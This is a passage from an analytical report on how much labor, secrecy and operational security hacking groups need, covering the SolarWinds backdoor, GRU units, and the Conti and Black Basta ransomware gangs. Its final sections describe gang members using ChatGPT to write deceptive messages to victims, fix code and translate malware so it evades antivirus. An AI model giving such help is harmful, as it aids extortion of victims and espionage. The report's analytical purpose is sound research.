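Smith also gave the best-known estimate of the operation's size. In February 2021 he told CBS News that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attacks. Later that month he told the Senate committee that at least 1,000 very skilled engineers had worked on them, and that he couldn't think of a similar operation involving so many people.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Smith how he knew. He said that Microsoft had estimated the number of intrusions and the work that went into each, then asked its threat hunters, the staff who search networks for intruders, how many people they thought were behind them. Microsoft had also asked people outside the company, and nobody had suggested that the estimate was wrong. The number is therefore an informed guess by people who had seen a lot of the evidence. In his answer, Smith did not give a range or a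 method for converting the amount of work into a number of people.

He also didn't say how long the engineers had worked, so the total labor can't be calculated from the headcount. A thousand people working for one month would put in 167,000 hours, less than RAND assigns to OC4, an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency. If they worked from the first probing in January 2019 until December 2020, they would put in nearly four million hours, close to the bottom of OC5.

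Errata Security (2021) argues that the true number was probably below 100. It says Microsoft estimated what its own engineers would need to reproduce the attack, and that reproducing software takes about ten times the effort of creating it. Companies have to build to a specification and check that they have met it, whereas hackers build whatever suits them and follow up whichever attempts succeed. The author's own scanning program, for example, took six months to write, but standard cost tools would value it at several million dollars.

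The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and the objection rests on a reporter's one-tweet summary of Smith's explanation. In the Senate, Smith said he had asked how many people were behind the attack, which is a different question from how many Microsoft would need. His engineers may still have judged by their own company's pace. But the code that tampered with SolarWinds's build process had to work every time without the developers noticing, which doesn't fit very well with hackers improvising.

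Gruber (2021), a technology writer who admitted he knew nothing about the details of the case, doubted the figure for two other reasons. The first was Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The law applies best to a single program whose parts depend on each other, and much less to 100 separate break-ins. The second was that 1,000 people would struggle to keep a secret. Intelligence agencies do keep secrets among large staffs by telling each person only what they need to know, but every additional person is still a risk.

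Gruber also pointed out that the 4,032 lines of code CBS News counted in the Orion update would be about four lines for each of 1,000 engineers, so they must have done more than write that code. Smith agreed that the attackers had written far more. Mandia's testimony suggests, however, that the intrusions themselves needed few people. He said that the attackers were active on FireEye's network for perhaps three hours on one day and then a couple of hours a week or so later. Spending three hours a week on each of 100 victims would take 300 hours a week, the work of seven or eight full-time operators. This estimate leaves out everyone who built tools, ran servers or read the stolen documents, and FireEye may not have been typical.

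Microsoft had its own reasons to stress the size of the attacking team, because a breach looks more excusable when the attacker is large. ProPublica later reported that the hackers had used a flaw that a Microsoft employee had identified. None of this makes Smith's figure of 1,000 engineers wrong.

Knowing exactly how many engineers worked on the operation would do little to explain why it stayed hidden for so long. The two-week wait probably took very little programming, and more engineers would not have made it work better. The attackers also ran the operation from servers in the United States, where the law bars the NSA from monitoring domestic networks. Smith told the senators that this looked like an IQ test the attackers had passed. Victims would probably have caught a thousand equally skilled engineers much sooner if their orders had been to take everything quickly.

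### Whether more labor could have replaced the restraint

With more labor, the attackers could have spied on more organizations, but each additional victim would have given someone another chance to find the backdoor. Suppose that each victim has a 1 percent chance of tracing an intrusion back to Orion, independently of the others. With 100 victims, the operation has about a 37 percent chance of staying hidden. With 1,000 victims, the chance is about one in 23,000. To keep the 37 percent chance with 1,000 victims, the attackers would have to cut the risk at each one to about 0.1 percent.

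The 1 percent figure is invented, but the relationship holds for any small risk. Attackers can use more labor to lower the risk per victim, for example by preparing more carefully and varying their tools. But labor could do little about the backdoor itself, because SolarWinds had sent the same few versions of it to thousands of customers. Anyone who understood one copy could tell the other customers what to look for.

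Several organizations came close to discovering the operation before FireEye discovered it. The Justice Department found suspicious traffic in May 2020 but did not understand what it meant. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two customer complaints that the company now thinks may have been related to the backdoor, one of which may have come from the Justice Department. SolarWinds investigated the first complaint with the customer and two security companies, but they didn't find the cause. The attackers' precautions therefore kept the operation from being discovered for at least six months after the first suspicion.

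FireEye discovered the intrusion in November 2020, when its security staff noticed that an employee's account had two phones registered to receive login codes. They called the employee, who knew nothing about the second phone. The attackers had left no obvious trace of how they got in, so FireEye put almost 100 people on the investigation. After they exhausted every other lead, the earliest sign of the intrusion they had was a SolarWinds server. The Orion update on that server held 18,000 files, and the investigators had to work through more than a million lines of low-level code to find the backdoor, in what Mandia called the last place anyone would look.

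The separation between the stages had made the backdoor very laborious to find, but it could not stop someone willing to do the work. Mandia told CBS News that FireEye would not have found the backdoor if it didn't investigate break-ins for a living. The attackers had picked this company out of thousands and stolen some of the tools it uses to test its clients' defenses. Smith suspected that the group targeted technology companies partly to learn what defenders knew about it. That may have seemed worth the risk, but no amount of extra work would have made FireEye a safe target, and leaving it alone would have required even more restraint.

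On December 13, FireEye described the backdoor and published signatures that other organizations could use to search for it. Unit 42's timeline ends that month with the seizure of the internet domain that the backdoor used to contact the attackers. The attackers had carefully kept their work on each victim separate for months, but this no longer protected them because every victim had the same backdoor.

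The attackers hid their identity somewhat longer. FireEye compared the evidence with 17 years of earlier cases and found no match, and it did not merge the group with APT29, its name for a known Russian group, until May 2022. But Mandia had already told the senators in 2021 that the behavior was most consistent with Russian espionage. He said investigators can recognize this group when it gets back into a company that has removed it, because it targets the same people and the same kinds of documents.

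## Russian military intelligence: operations that continued after exposure

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, has kept its hacking far less secret than the SVR kept its work inside SolarWinds. Western governments have published its officers' names, ranks, photographs and office addresses. The same units are still hacking, so their record is a good test of how much operational security an attacker needs.

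Much of what the public knows about these units comes from two American indictments of 2018, which together name 16 officers. An indictment is only an accusation, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers* (2018). A jury is unlikely to test the evidence. The seven officers charged that October were in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts, according to Dark Reading's *US Indicts 7 Russian Intel Officers for Hacking Anti-Doping Organizations*.

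### Two units and one election

Prosecutors charged 12 officers over interference in the 2016 presidential election in *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Nine belonged to Unit 26165, which did most of the hacking. One of its departments broke into email accounts and networks, mainly by tricking people into giving away their passwords. Another built and ran X-Agent, a program that recorded what victims typed and what was on their screens. In this second department, one officer developed X-Agent, another helped test it before use, and a third monitored the infected computers.

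The other three officers belonged to Unit 74455, in a different building that the GRU called the Tower. The unit ran servers and social media accounts and helped publish the stolen documents under two false identities, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0. It also carried out its own hacking against state election offices and a company that sold voter-registration software. In one break-in it stole information on about 500,000 voters.

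Six of the 12 people charged were commanders or supervisors. Prosecutors may have preferred to charge senior people, so the true proportion is probably lower, but a count of hours spent hacking would leave out almost all of the work these six did.

The two units had to coordinate closely. The hackers got into the Democratic National Committee (DNC) network on April 18, 2016. The GRU registered the DCLeaks website the next day and launched it in June. On June 14 the DNC and its security company publicly blamed the Russian government. The following afternoon someone logged in to a Moscow server run by Unit 74455 and searched for English phrases such as "worldwide known". About two hours later Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, used several of them in his first blog post.

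Those searches became some of the best evidence against the unit. Prosecutors did not explain how investigators got them, but they could have come from a search company or from the server itself. An AI model could now write the same post in better English without anyone having to look up phrases. That would save perhaps an hour of labor. It would also remove the clue, unless the company running the model kept a record of the request.

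Payments were a weaker point because the officers drew on the same pools of money for different jobs, though they used false names and hundreds of email accounts. One pool paid for both the server that hosted DCLeaks and an account they later used to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter page. Other shared payments and accounts connected the publishers to the hackers. The officers laundered more than $95,000, mostly in bitcoin, to rent servers and register websites. That is less than a tenth of RAND's budget for a criminal syndicate at OC3, though the $95,000 excludes salaries and everything the GRU already owned.

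### Noticed in May, still publishing in November

The DNC and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, learned in May 2016 that they had been hacked. They hired a security company, which began removing the intruders by June. One of the officers looked up what the company had published about their hacking tools, and on June 20 the officers spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to X-Agent in the DCCC's network. In September they copied data from DNC computers hosted by a cloud provider, and a version of X-Agent remained in the DNC's own network until October.

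By then, the officers already had the emails, so losing access to the networks would not stop the main operation. On July 22, three days before the Democratic convention, an organization widely identified as WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 of the DNC's emails and documents. Between October 7 and November 7, it released over 50,000 documents stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign.

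Russian military intelligence also kept hacking election offices after defenders noticed. In August 2016 the FBI issued an alert that identified some of the servers involved. Anatoliy Kovalev, the officer charged with this part of the operation, deleted his search history. In November he and his colleagues sent over 100 emails carrying malicious software to people who ran elections in Florida.

### A rental car in The Hague

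The GRU sent people abroad when it couldn't get what it wanted by hacking from Moscow. The October indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, describes teams from Unit 26165 that traveled with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. In 2016 they went to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne to hack anti-doping officials, who had exposed Russia's state doping program. A colleague in Russia researched hotel networks for the team in Rio. Unit 74455 ran the accounts that published athletes' medical records.

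A Canadian official in Lausanne found a badly misspelled email in their "sent" folder that they had not written. Despite this obvious sign of an intrusion, the hackers kept their access to the official's organization for nearly five more weeks.

The team had less time in The Hague. In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in England. Four GRU officers flew in from Moscow on April 10. General Onno Eichelsheim, then head of the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD), described what followed in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. The MIVD noticed the men on April 11 and, partly thanks to intelligence from a partner service, worked out what they were preparing. On April 13 the officers parked a rental car beside the OPCW's headquarters,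 with an antenna hidden under a jacket in the trunk. The MIVD intervened that afternoon, kept the equipment and escorted the men out of the country the same day.

Eichelsheim credited the men with considerable security awareness. They carried many phones and took the trash from their hotel room with them. But one of them, Aleksei Morenets, still had the receipt for a taxi that had picked him up at a back entrance of Unit 26165's barracks and taken him to the Moscow airport. The taxi company confirmed that the receipt was genuine, according to Meduza's *Taxi company confirms authenticity of receipt taken from GRU agent in Netherlands* (2018). Some of the phones had first connected to a network through the tower nearest the same barracks. Equipment seized from another of the men, Evgenii Serebriakov, held traces of earlier trips to Rio, Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur.

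The names on the four passports were real, though Dutch and British officials at first assumed they were aliases, according to Small Wars Journal. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) describes how its researchers found Morenets in a Russian car database, with his Lada registered to the unit's address. Searching for that address gave them 305 people, with their passport numbers and in most cases their phone numbers. Bellingcat did not claim that all of them were officers. A tweet quoted by Small Wars Journal suggests that people registered their cars there because drivers on such a list escape police stops, fines and car tax. If so, many people in a secret unit made themselves easier to identify for personal benefit.

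### Detected, attributed, named and stopped

The MIVD was already watching the men in The Hague when it found the receipt that commentators treated as their great blunder. If Morenets had thrown it away, the operation would have ended at the same hour, but the Dutch would have known a little less about who was behind it. The men had already failed to avoid detection, and the receipt and the phones then helped with attribution by pointing to a particular unit. Their real names and Morenets's car registration, which dated from 2011 or earlier, exposed their personal identities. In the Canadian case, investigators found that Dmitriy Badin, a supervisor in Unit 26165, had compiled one of the hacking tools left behind.

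Attribution can also be partial or uncertain. Security companies usually begin with a group of intrusions that look alike and only later, if ever, connect them to an office. In *Mueller indicts 12 Russian military intel officers for DNC hacks*, John Hultquist of FireEye told SC Magazine that Unit 26165 looked a lot like APT28, a group his company already tracked. He had also been following a second group, which he believed was behind the attacks on election systems that prosecutors now tied to Unit 74455. In 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still wrote only that APT28 is "almost certainly" Unit 26165, in *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations*.

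The dates below show that these events depend little on each other. The last row is about a network of hijacked internet routers that Unit 26165 had used since at least 2024.

| Operation | Defenders noticed | Public attribution | Officers named | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party, 2016 | May 2016 | June 14, 2016 | July 13, 2018 | Releases went on until November 2016 |
| The Hague, 2018 | April 11, 2018 | October 4, 2018 | October 4, 2018 | MIVD stopped it on April 13, 2018 |
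| Hijacked routers | By April 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None in the US announcement | FBI shut down the American part |

The Democrats could not stop the 2016 operation, even though they attributed it within weeks. Dutch authorities stopped the one in the Netherlands within two days and did not disclose it for nearly six months.

### What exposure cost the GRU

The Dutch defense minister told parliament that publicly exposing four GRU officers would hamper any further international operations, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018). The GRU lost the men's equipment, which stayed in the Netherlands, and a planned operation in Switzerland. The men had already bought train tickets there and planned to hack a laboratory that was analyzing the Skripal poison. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455,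 according to MITRE's *Sandworm Team*, which uses the security industry's name for the unit.

Exposure does not seem to have ended the officers' careers. Britain froze the assets of 18 GRU officers in July 2025, and nine of them were among the 16 whom the United States had charged in 2018. Viktor Netyksho, who commanded Unit 26165 during the election operation, was still serving, as a major general, according to OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025). Serebriakov, whose equipment had revealed so much, was sanctioned for leading Unit 74455. README's *Sandworm's kingpin, a CISA ransomware pilot and pandemic scams* cites a Wired report that he had led the unit since spring 2022, four years after the MIVD sent him home.

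Britain sanctioned eight more officers that December, according to *Profile* (2025), a factsheet from its foreign ministry, the FCDO. Britain also sanctioned three of the agency's senior leaders in July 2026, according to the FCDO's announcement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

Both units also kept working. In late 2022 Unit 74455 probably tripped a Ukrainian substation's circuit breakers, causing a power cut (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*). Citing Ukraine's security service, the original version of the UK government's factsheet, *Profile* (2025), reports an attack in December 2023 that knocked out a phone company with 24 million customers. It also describes how Unit 26165 broke into security cameras in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries to track aid shipments.

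The loss of the hijacked routers was more serious. The GRU had taken over thousands of them in homes and small offices around the world and used software to pick out the few users worth spying on. Unlike the SVR in the SolarWinds operation, the GRU accepted thousands of victims it had no use for, any of whom might have led investigators to the network. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI obtained a court's permission in April 2026 to reset the routers in the United States. It had no such power over routers in other countries. Six months later, Symantec reported that the same unit had broken into a shipbuilder, an aircraft engine maker and a law enforcement agency (Starks, 2026, *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency*).

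The Dutch minister may still have been right about travel, since none of the later operations that Britain lists for Unit 26165 clearly involved a team on site. But the war in Ukraine must also have made it harder for Russian officers to travel in Europe, and the list would not include a team that nobody caught.

### Who can afford to be identified

An officer whom the United States has charged can keep his job as long as he stays in Russia. This is the legal cover that RAND lists at OC4. Criminals usually have no such protection, and police or a disgruntled insider can break up a whole gang. Even if a gang used AI to match the output of Unit 26165, its members would still have to stay anonymous. The head of Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group, announced his retirement a few weeks after journalists reported who he was, though he said he was leaving because the war had worn on his nerves,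 according to The Record's *Leader of Russian hacktivist group Killnet 'retires,' appoints new head*.

Some criminals are less vulnerable. The United States charged and sanctioned the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, in 2019. The Insider's *Organizer of hitmen from FSB's Vympel unit, along with six other Russians* reports later allegations that a man from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, worked with the group. Hackers' safety depends on whether a government is willing to protect them, and it may protect people who are not on its payroll.

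A state can also protect its people better than their operations. The officers in The Hague went home safely, but their operation ended. Discovery also ended the SVR's use of the SolarWinds backdoor and cut off the makers of Stuxnet from the program. In each case the attackers still needed something that defenders could take away, such as a car full of equipment or a server. The GRU, however, already had much of what it needed by the time the Democrats noticed it in 2016. Poor operational security is therefore tolerable mainly when a state wants to leak documents or cause a blackout, and much less so when it wants to keep spying.

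Even this account may understate how much exposure hampers the GRU. Nobody outside the agency knows which operations it canceled after 2018, or how much more its officers would have done if their names had stayed secret.

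## Conti: a ransomware gang organized as a company

Conti was a mostly Russian-speaking gang that broke into companies' networks, copied their files and then encrypted the originals. It demanded a ransom for the key and threatened to publish the copies. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) counts at least 700 victims from the gang's appearance in 2020 to early 2022. Conti hired through job sites, kept offices and paid wages twice a month, even though a gang has more reason than the GRU to stay small and anonymous, because it can't make its hackers military officers.

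The details come from the gang's own messages, which a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began publishing on February 27, 2022. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied 168,624 of them, sent under 463 aliases since June 2020, and traced the Bitcoin addresses they contained. The record is incomplete because staff encrypted some conversations and mostly dealt with victims through a separate system, so the chats contain far more about wages than about ransoms.

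### Managers, wages and unpaid bills

According to KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), Conti's members first worked on several ransomware projects and only later formed a single group. Its leader, a man who called himself Stern, set the plans and paid many of the salaries. He alternated between checking on everyone's work and disappearing for days. Mango handled general management, Buza ran the programmers, and Target ran the hacking teams and the offices. Bentley managed the testers and the "crypters", who altered the malware until antivirus programs no longer recognized it. Other staff recruited, maintained servers, reverse-engineered other people's software, researched victims' finances or negotiated.

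Gray and colleagues ranked the aliases by how connected they were to others in the chats, and the top five all belonged to managers. They conclude that the gang's most important members were the people who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. The ranking partly reflects this chat server's purpose, since team leads used it to ask managers for money and the hackers had their own server.

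Much of the work was dull. According to Krebs on Security (2022), Bentley told a new tester that he would have to recheck the malware about every four hours, because Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus that often. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week, with schedules staggered so that someone was always on duty. Managers fined people for poor work and used the money for an employee-of-the-month prize worth half a month's salary. The hackers were on call even at New Year. Many low-level employees burned out and left, so the gang was always recruiting.

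Despite having managers, Conti was bad at simple coordination. Several times a week, someone in the chats asked for money to pay an overdue bill for servers or internet domains. In September 2020, an employee called Carter told Stern that they had forgotten to renew a domain and had probably lost the infected computers that depended on it. In March 2021, the fund for such bills was $1,240 short, although the gang took in at least $180 million that year. A missed payment could undo the hackers' work. Ordinary software could have prevented these lapses, and an AI agent certainly could.

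### From an infected computer to a laundered ransom

An attack often began with Trickbot or Emotet, two malware families that infected large numbers of computers. A manager called Veron ran the Emotet campaigns, and Bentley's teams kept the malware undetected. On an average day the malware gave Conti access to tens of thousands of computers, most of them worthless to it. Staff used commercial databases to pick out the ones inside large companies and passed these to the hackers, who tried to take over the whole network, copy the data and encrypt it. Conti's researchers then estimated what the victim could afford, and its negotiators bargained over the ransom.

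Another article in the Krebs on Security series (2022) covers Conti's negotiation in December 2021 with LeMans, a Wisconsin distributor of motorcycle and other powersports equipment. Tramp, a senior manager, and his subordinate Bio worked on it for Conti. Tramp told Bio that they had a partner who had long worked with LeMans's negotiator. He passed on a message in which the negotiator wrote that the company's board would go no higher than $1 million and asked whether Conti had found any insurance papers or bank statements, because he could use those to bargain. The stolen files could therefore serve both as a threat and as evidence of what the victim could pay. LeMans declined to comment, and the article does not give the outcome.

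Conti's negotiators and researchers earned a commission of 0.5 to 1 percent, according to Check Point Research. On a $1 million ransom that is $5,000 to $10,000, or several months' pay for most employees.

Conti often had to share ransoms with affiliates, outside hackers who carried out attacks with its ransomware and took most of the money. Gray and colleagues found that 17 of 32 known Conti payment addresses had immediately split the money in two by an exact percentage. The gang's share ranged from 5 to 40 percent and was most often 20. Managers watched these transfers closely. When Bio was handling a large ransom payment, he noticed Tramp monitoring him and asked whether Tramp trusted him. Tramp answered that nobody could fully trust people off the street who had never seen that kind of money.

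The gang and its affiliates then moved the money through cryptocurrency exchanges. Gray and colleagues found that $17.9 million of the ransoms they traced to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, went to the exchange Huobi, $14.4 million to Ren (a service for swapping cryptocurrencies), and $12.6 million to Binance. Staff were less careful with their pay. Wallets mentioned in the chats, many of them used for wages, sent $4.3 million to Gemini, a regulated American exchange that checks its customers' identities.

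### What the labor cost and what it earned

In one message to Stern, Mango listed 81 people with a combined payroll of $146,294 a month. That is an average of $1,806 each, or about $11 an hour. At this wage, the 12-hour puzzle that GPT-5.5 solved for $1.73 would cost about $130 in human labor, compared with $600 at $50 an hour.

Other headcounts for the gang range from 62 in mid-July 2021 to a little over 100. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year, Conti used between 124,000 and 200,000 hours of salaried labor annually. The upper figure equals RAND's figure for a single OC4 operation, an ordinary one by a leading intelligence agency, but Conti spread its hours over hundreds of operations. With roughly 350 known victims a year, it used between 350 and 570 hours per victim, far below the 5,000 at which OC3, RAND's level for criminal syndicates, begins. Counting the affiliates' work would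 raise this figure, and counting victims who paid quietly would lower it.

Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021. Mango's payroll comes to about $1.8 million a year, or 1 percent of that. It is fairer to compare the payroll with what the gang had left after paying affiliates. If the gang kept 20 percent, it had $36 million, and the payroll was 5 percent of that. Gray and colleagues traced much larger salary payments, totaling $21.9 million. Over the 20 months of chats, that is about $13 million a year, or more than a third of the $36 million. Mango's list covered only part of the gang, and managers earned far more than the people on it. Addresses that Tramp seems to have claimed as his own received $1.2 million.

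Conti could afford more staff, even at the higher figure, but finding, keeping and trusting them was harder. In May 2021 Stern wanted to hire 100 more people, which would have cost $2.2 million a year at Mango's average wage. An AI model able to do all the work on Mango's list would therefore have helped Conti mainly by removing the need to recruit, and would have saved it little money.

The number of hackers is harder to estimate. The 81 people on Mango's list seem to have been mostly programmers and testers. Gray and colleagues found 54 aliases on the hackers' server. If each alias was one person and none was also on Mango's list, hackers made up 40 percent of the combined 135. This is a rough guess, partly because the paper elsewhere gives 248 users for the same server.

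Black Basta, a gang that several of Conti's people joined, allows a better count because its chats leaked in 2025. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) lists the role of nearly every account in those chats. The table sorts the accounts by main role. Core accounts are those active for at least 250 days.

| Main work | All 49 accounts | 21 core accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks, cracking passwords, deploying ransomware | 18 (37%) | 10 (48%) |
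| Deceiving victims' employees by email or phone | 10 (20%) | 2 (10%) |
| Building and disguising malware, running servers, technical advice | 12 (24%) | 6 (29%) |
| Leading, negotiating, handling stolen data or money | 8 (16%) | 3 (14%) |
| Unknown | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Between a third and a half of the 49 accounts belonged to people who did technical intrusion, and the rest belonged to people who supported or managed it. The number of people was smaller than the number of accounts, because Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* identifies three of the accounts as the same programmer. Several people listed as technical staff also gave orders, so this sorting understates how many had a command role. The leader, who used the name gg, wrote more than 40 percent of the messages.

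### Hiring strangers while keeping a secret

Conti could not find enough criminals, so it also recruited people who did not know they were joining a gang. Its recruiters used software to access résumés on a Russian job site without permission. They removed candidates' names before passing the résumés to their prospective managers. In one interview, a manager described the company's business as software for penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's consent.

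Some recruits went a long time without knowing what they were working on. A programmer called Zulas, who probably built the system behind Trickbot, was so unguarded that he mentioned his real name in the chat. When his manager remarked that half the world had seen his work, Zulas did not understand, and the manager told him that the system was for analyzing advertisements. Stern told a colleague that the method was to have a programmer work on one module without seeing the whole project, and to give him a raise if he eventually worked out what it was for. By then nothing bad had happened to him, Stern explained, so he usually stayed.

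Like Conti, intelligence agencies limit what each person knows, but they also vet their staff first and can prosecute those who talk. Conti relied on fines, dismissal and surveillance instead. One manager ordered a weekly check on what the gang's administrators were doing, and the leaders several times fired many employees at once after internal security breaches. These mass firings protected the gang for a while, but they also meant it had to hire more strangers.

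Conti wrote down its instructions for new people. In August 2021, an affiliate with a grievance posted these training materials on a criminal forum, along with the addresses of some of the gang's servers. The central chat servers let a few managers direct scores of people who never met, but they were a similar weakness because they kept a copy of everything. According to Check Point Research, a former security tester had once hacked the chat system to ask Stern for a job, so the gang had some warning that an outsider could get in.

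*Inside LockBit* (2025) describes a rival gang, LockBit, that was even less selective than Conti. Affiliates could join its entry-level program for $777, and the gang's leaked user database contained passwords such as "Lockbit123".

Labor-hours may understate what AI adds for a criminal gang, because they don't measure secrecy. A gang that uses an AI agent to test its malware every four hours doesn't have to recruit a person who might wonder why the job pays in bitcoin. Formal models of secrecy and group size assume that the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If that is right, a gang that replaced 80 employees with AI would lower its risk of a leak as well as gain 160,000 hours of work. It would still have to keep its instructions and records somewhere, and someone could still steal them.

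### The post about the war

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Conti announced on its website that it fully supported the Russian government and would strike back at anyone who attacked Russia online. It softened the statement within hours. The leak began two days later. Most accounts credit a Ukrainian security researcher, but the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime notes conflicting reports, some of which blame an affiliate who opposed the war. The leaker still had access on March 2, when ContiLeaks published new messages, including some in which members discussed the leak.

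The decision to take sides may not have come from Conti's leader, Stern, who had gone silent in mid-January. Two years later, a negotiator called Tinker told gg that Jumper, from another team, had posted the pro-Russian text, and that Tinker himself had then changed it to say the gang was for peace. This is one man's recollection, and he had reason to present himself as the sensible one. If he was right, nobody at Conti approved public statements, although the gang had managers for its other work.

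Ransomware gangs depend on their reputation more than spies do, because a victim who pays for a key, or for a promise to delete stolen files, has to believe that the gang will keep its word. Conti's negotiators told victims that it always did. After the post about the war, victims also had to consider whether paying would break sanctions on Russia. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs*, an opinion article, argues that victims therefore stopped paying and that this ruined the gang. Tinker and gg partly confirmed this when they discussed Conti in 2024. They recalled that sanctions had kept victims from paying, and they did not want to go through 2022 again.

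But the gang was in trouble before it posted anything. Staff had complained about missing wages in January and February, and a few days before the leak a manager told the hackers to take two or three months off because the gang was getting public attention and its bosses had disappeared. Conti still kept attacking targets, including government networks in Costa Rica. Its websites went offline on May 19, 2022. Tech Newsday's *Conti ransomware brand is dead, but gang restructures* cites the security firm AdvIntel as saying that the Costa Rica attack was a diversion while the leaders split the gang into smaller groups. One of those groups, Black Basta, had already started in April, which fits a planned split better than a sudden collapse.

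*Ransom War*, Max Smeets's book largely about Conti, analyzes ransomware gangs using three elements, which Kirkus Reviews summarizes as the way a group operates, its organizational structure, and its branding and reputation. Smeets also lists what a state needs for a cyber force in *No Shortcuts*, but only organization appears under the same name in both lists. In *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets*, a Lawfare podcast interview, he discusses what he calls the trust paradox, which is that people who live by extortion need their victims to trust them.

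A gang that gets all its labor from AI would still start without a reputation, and victims would have little reason to believe its promises. This matters less if a new gang can earn trust quickly. Black Basta took in an estimated $100 million or more under a name unknown before 2022, so reputation is a weaker barrier than Smeets's scheme might suggest, at least for experienced people who know how to negotiate and which affiliates to call.

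### Black Basta repeats the pattern

Black Basta was smaller than Conti and more tightly run. Its members worked from offices in Moscow, where some of them also slept, and they needed permission to leave. Yoshikawa and colleagues think that the isolation was partly meant to prevent leaks, but on February 11, 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers published about 200,000 of the gang's messages from September 2023 to September 2024. The leaker claimed that the gang had attacked Russian banks, though Trellix found no evidence of such attacks in the chats. As with Conti, the leak came after the gang had begun to fail. Communications of the ACM reports that Black Basta had listed no new victims since January 11.

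The turning point was probably Black Basta's attack on Ascension, a large American hospital chain, in May 2024. Conti had also had a rule against attacking health care, but it crippled Ireland's public health service in 2021 anyway. The Ascension attack drew far more attention than Black Basta wanted, and a mistake in the gang's own software had spoiled the encryption. gg called a meeting in the office and ordered everyone to change SIM cards and servers. He also planned a new ransomware brand, and the programmer who would build it assured him that only the two of them would have the source code. They worried that researchers would recognize the gang at once under any name.

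Both Trellix and Yoshikawa and colleagues identify gg as the gang's leader. The Cipher Brief seems to be mistaken in describing him as an affiliate who had to impose a ban on attacking hospitals himself, and in taking this as a sign of weak central control. The gang's problem was closer to too much central control, with one man involved in nearly every decision.

German police say that this man is Oleg Nefedov, a Russian. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, they allege that he chose the targets, recruited staff, gave them tasks, took part in negotiations and paid the members. Trellix connects gg to Tramp, the manager who had watched Bio's transfer at Conti, because Bio calls gg "Tramp" in the leaked chats. German police also say that Stern is Vitaly Kovalev, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. American and British authorities had sanctioned Kovalev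 as a senior figure in February 2023, but police did not publicly name him as the founder and leader until 2025, three years after the leak.

Neither leak led to prison for the alleged leaders. Armenia detained Nefedov in June 2024, while he was still running Black Basta, but he left the courthouse and disappeared. Analyst1 (2025) found in the leaked data a flight that took him to Moscow on June 23. gg later told a colleague that he had called Russian officials, who flew in to get him out. The chats have a gap of about two weeks at that time, but the only evidence that officials helped him is his own word. In January 2026 police put Nefedov on European and Interpol wanted lists and searched the homes of two suspected password crackers in Ukraine. Bitdefender reports that German police believe he lives in Russia. If gg told the truth, a criminal who stays on good terms with the right officials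 can get some of the protection that GRU officers have.

### ChatGPT in the leaked chats

Conti's messages end nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Black Basta's members used it for several tasks. According to Trellix, gg bought accounts on an online marketplace and shared them. When a hacker accidentally alerted one of the victim's employees by logging in to a computer in use, he had ChatGPT write a reassuring message about a routine network check. A programmer used it to find an error in his code. gg told another programmer to have it translate malware into a different programming language after antivirus software began to catch the original. Abnormal Security's *Exploring Black Basta’s Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* quotes messages from October 2023 in which gg shares an article about WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and tells someone to find out where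 to get it.

In all these cases a person used AI to do the same job faster. The closest evidence of AI taking over a role is a remark by Tinker. When gg asked him to collect contact details for people at victim companies, Tinker replied that the new ChatGPT was automating everything through its programming interface. He didn't say how well it worked or whether anyone lost a job. Conti had employed a team of four for open-source research, at $9,000 a month in total. Replacing the team would have saved $108,000 a year, or 0.06 percent of Conti's reported revenue for 2021.

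The chats end in September 2024, before AI agents could carry out long attacks, so they can't show what a gang would delegate to agents now. Black Basta was then still adding people to talk to victims. Five of its 49 accounts belonged to phone operators or their manager, who helped trick employees into letting the hackers in.

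## GTG-1002: an espionage group that delegated tactical work to AI

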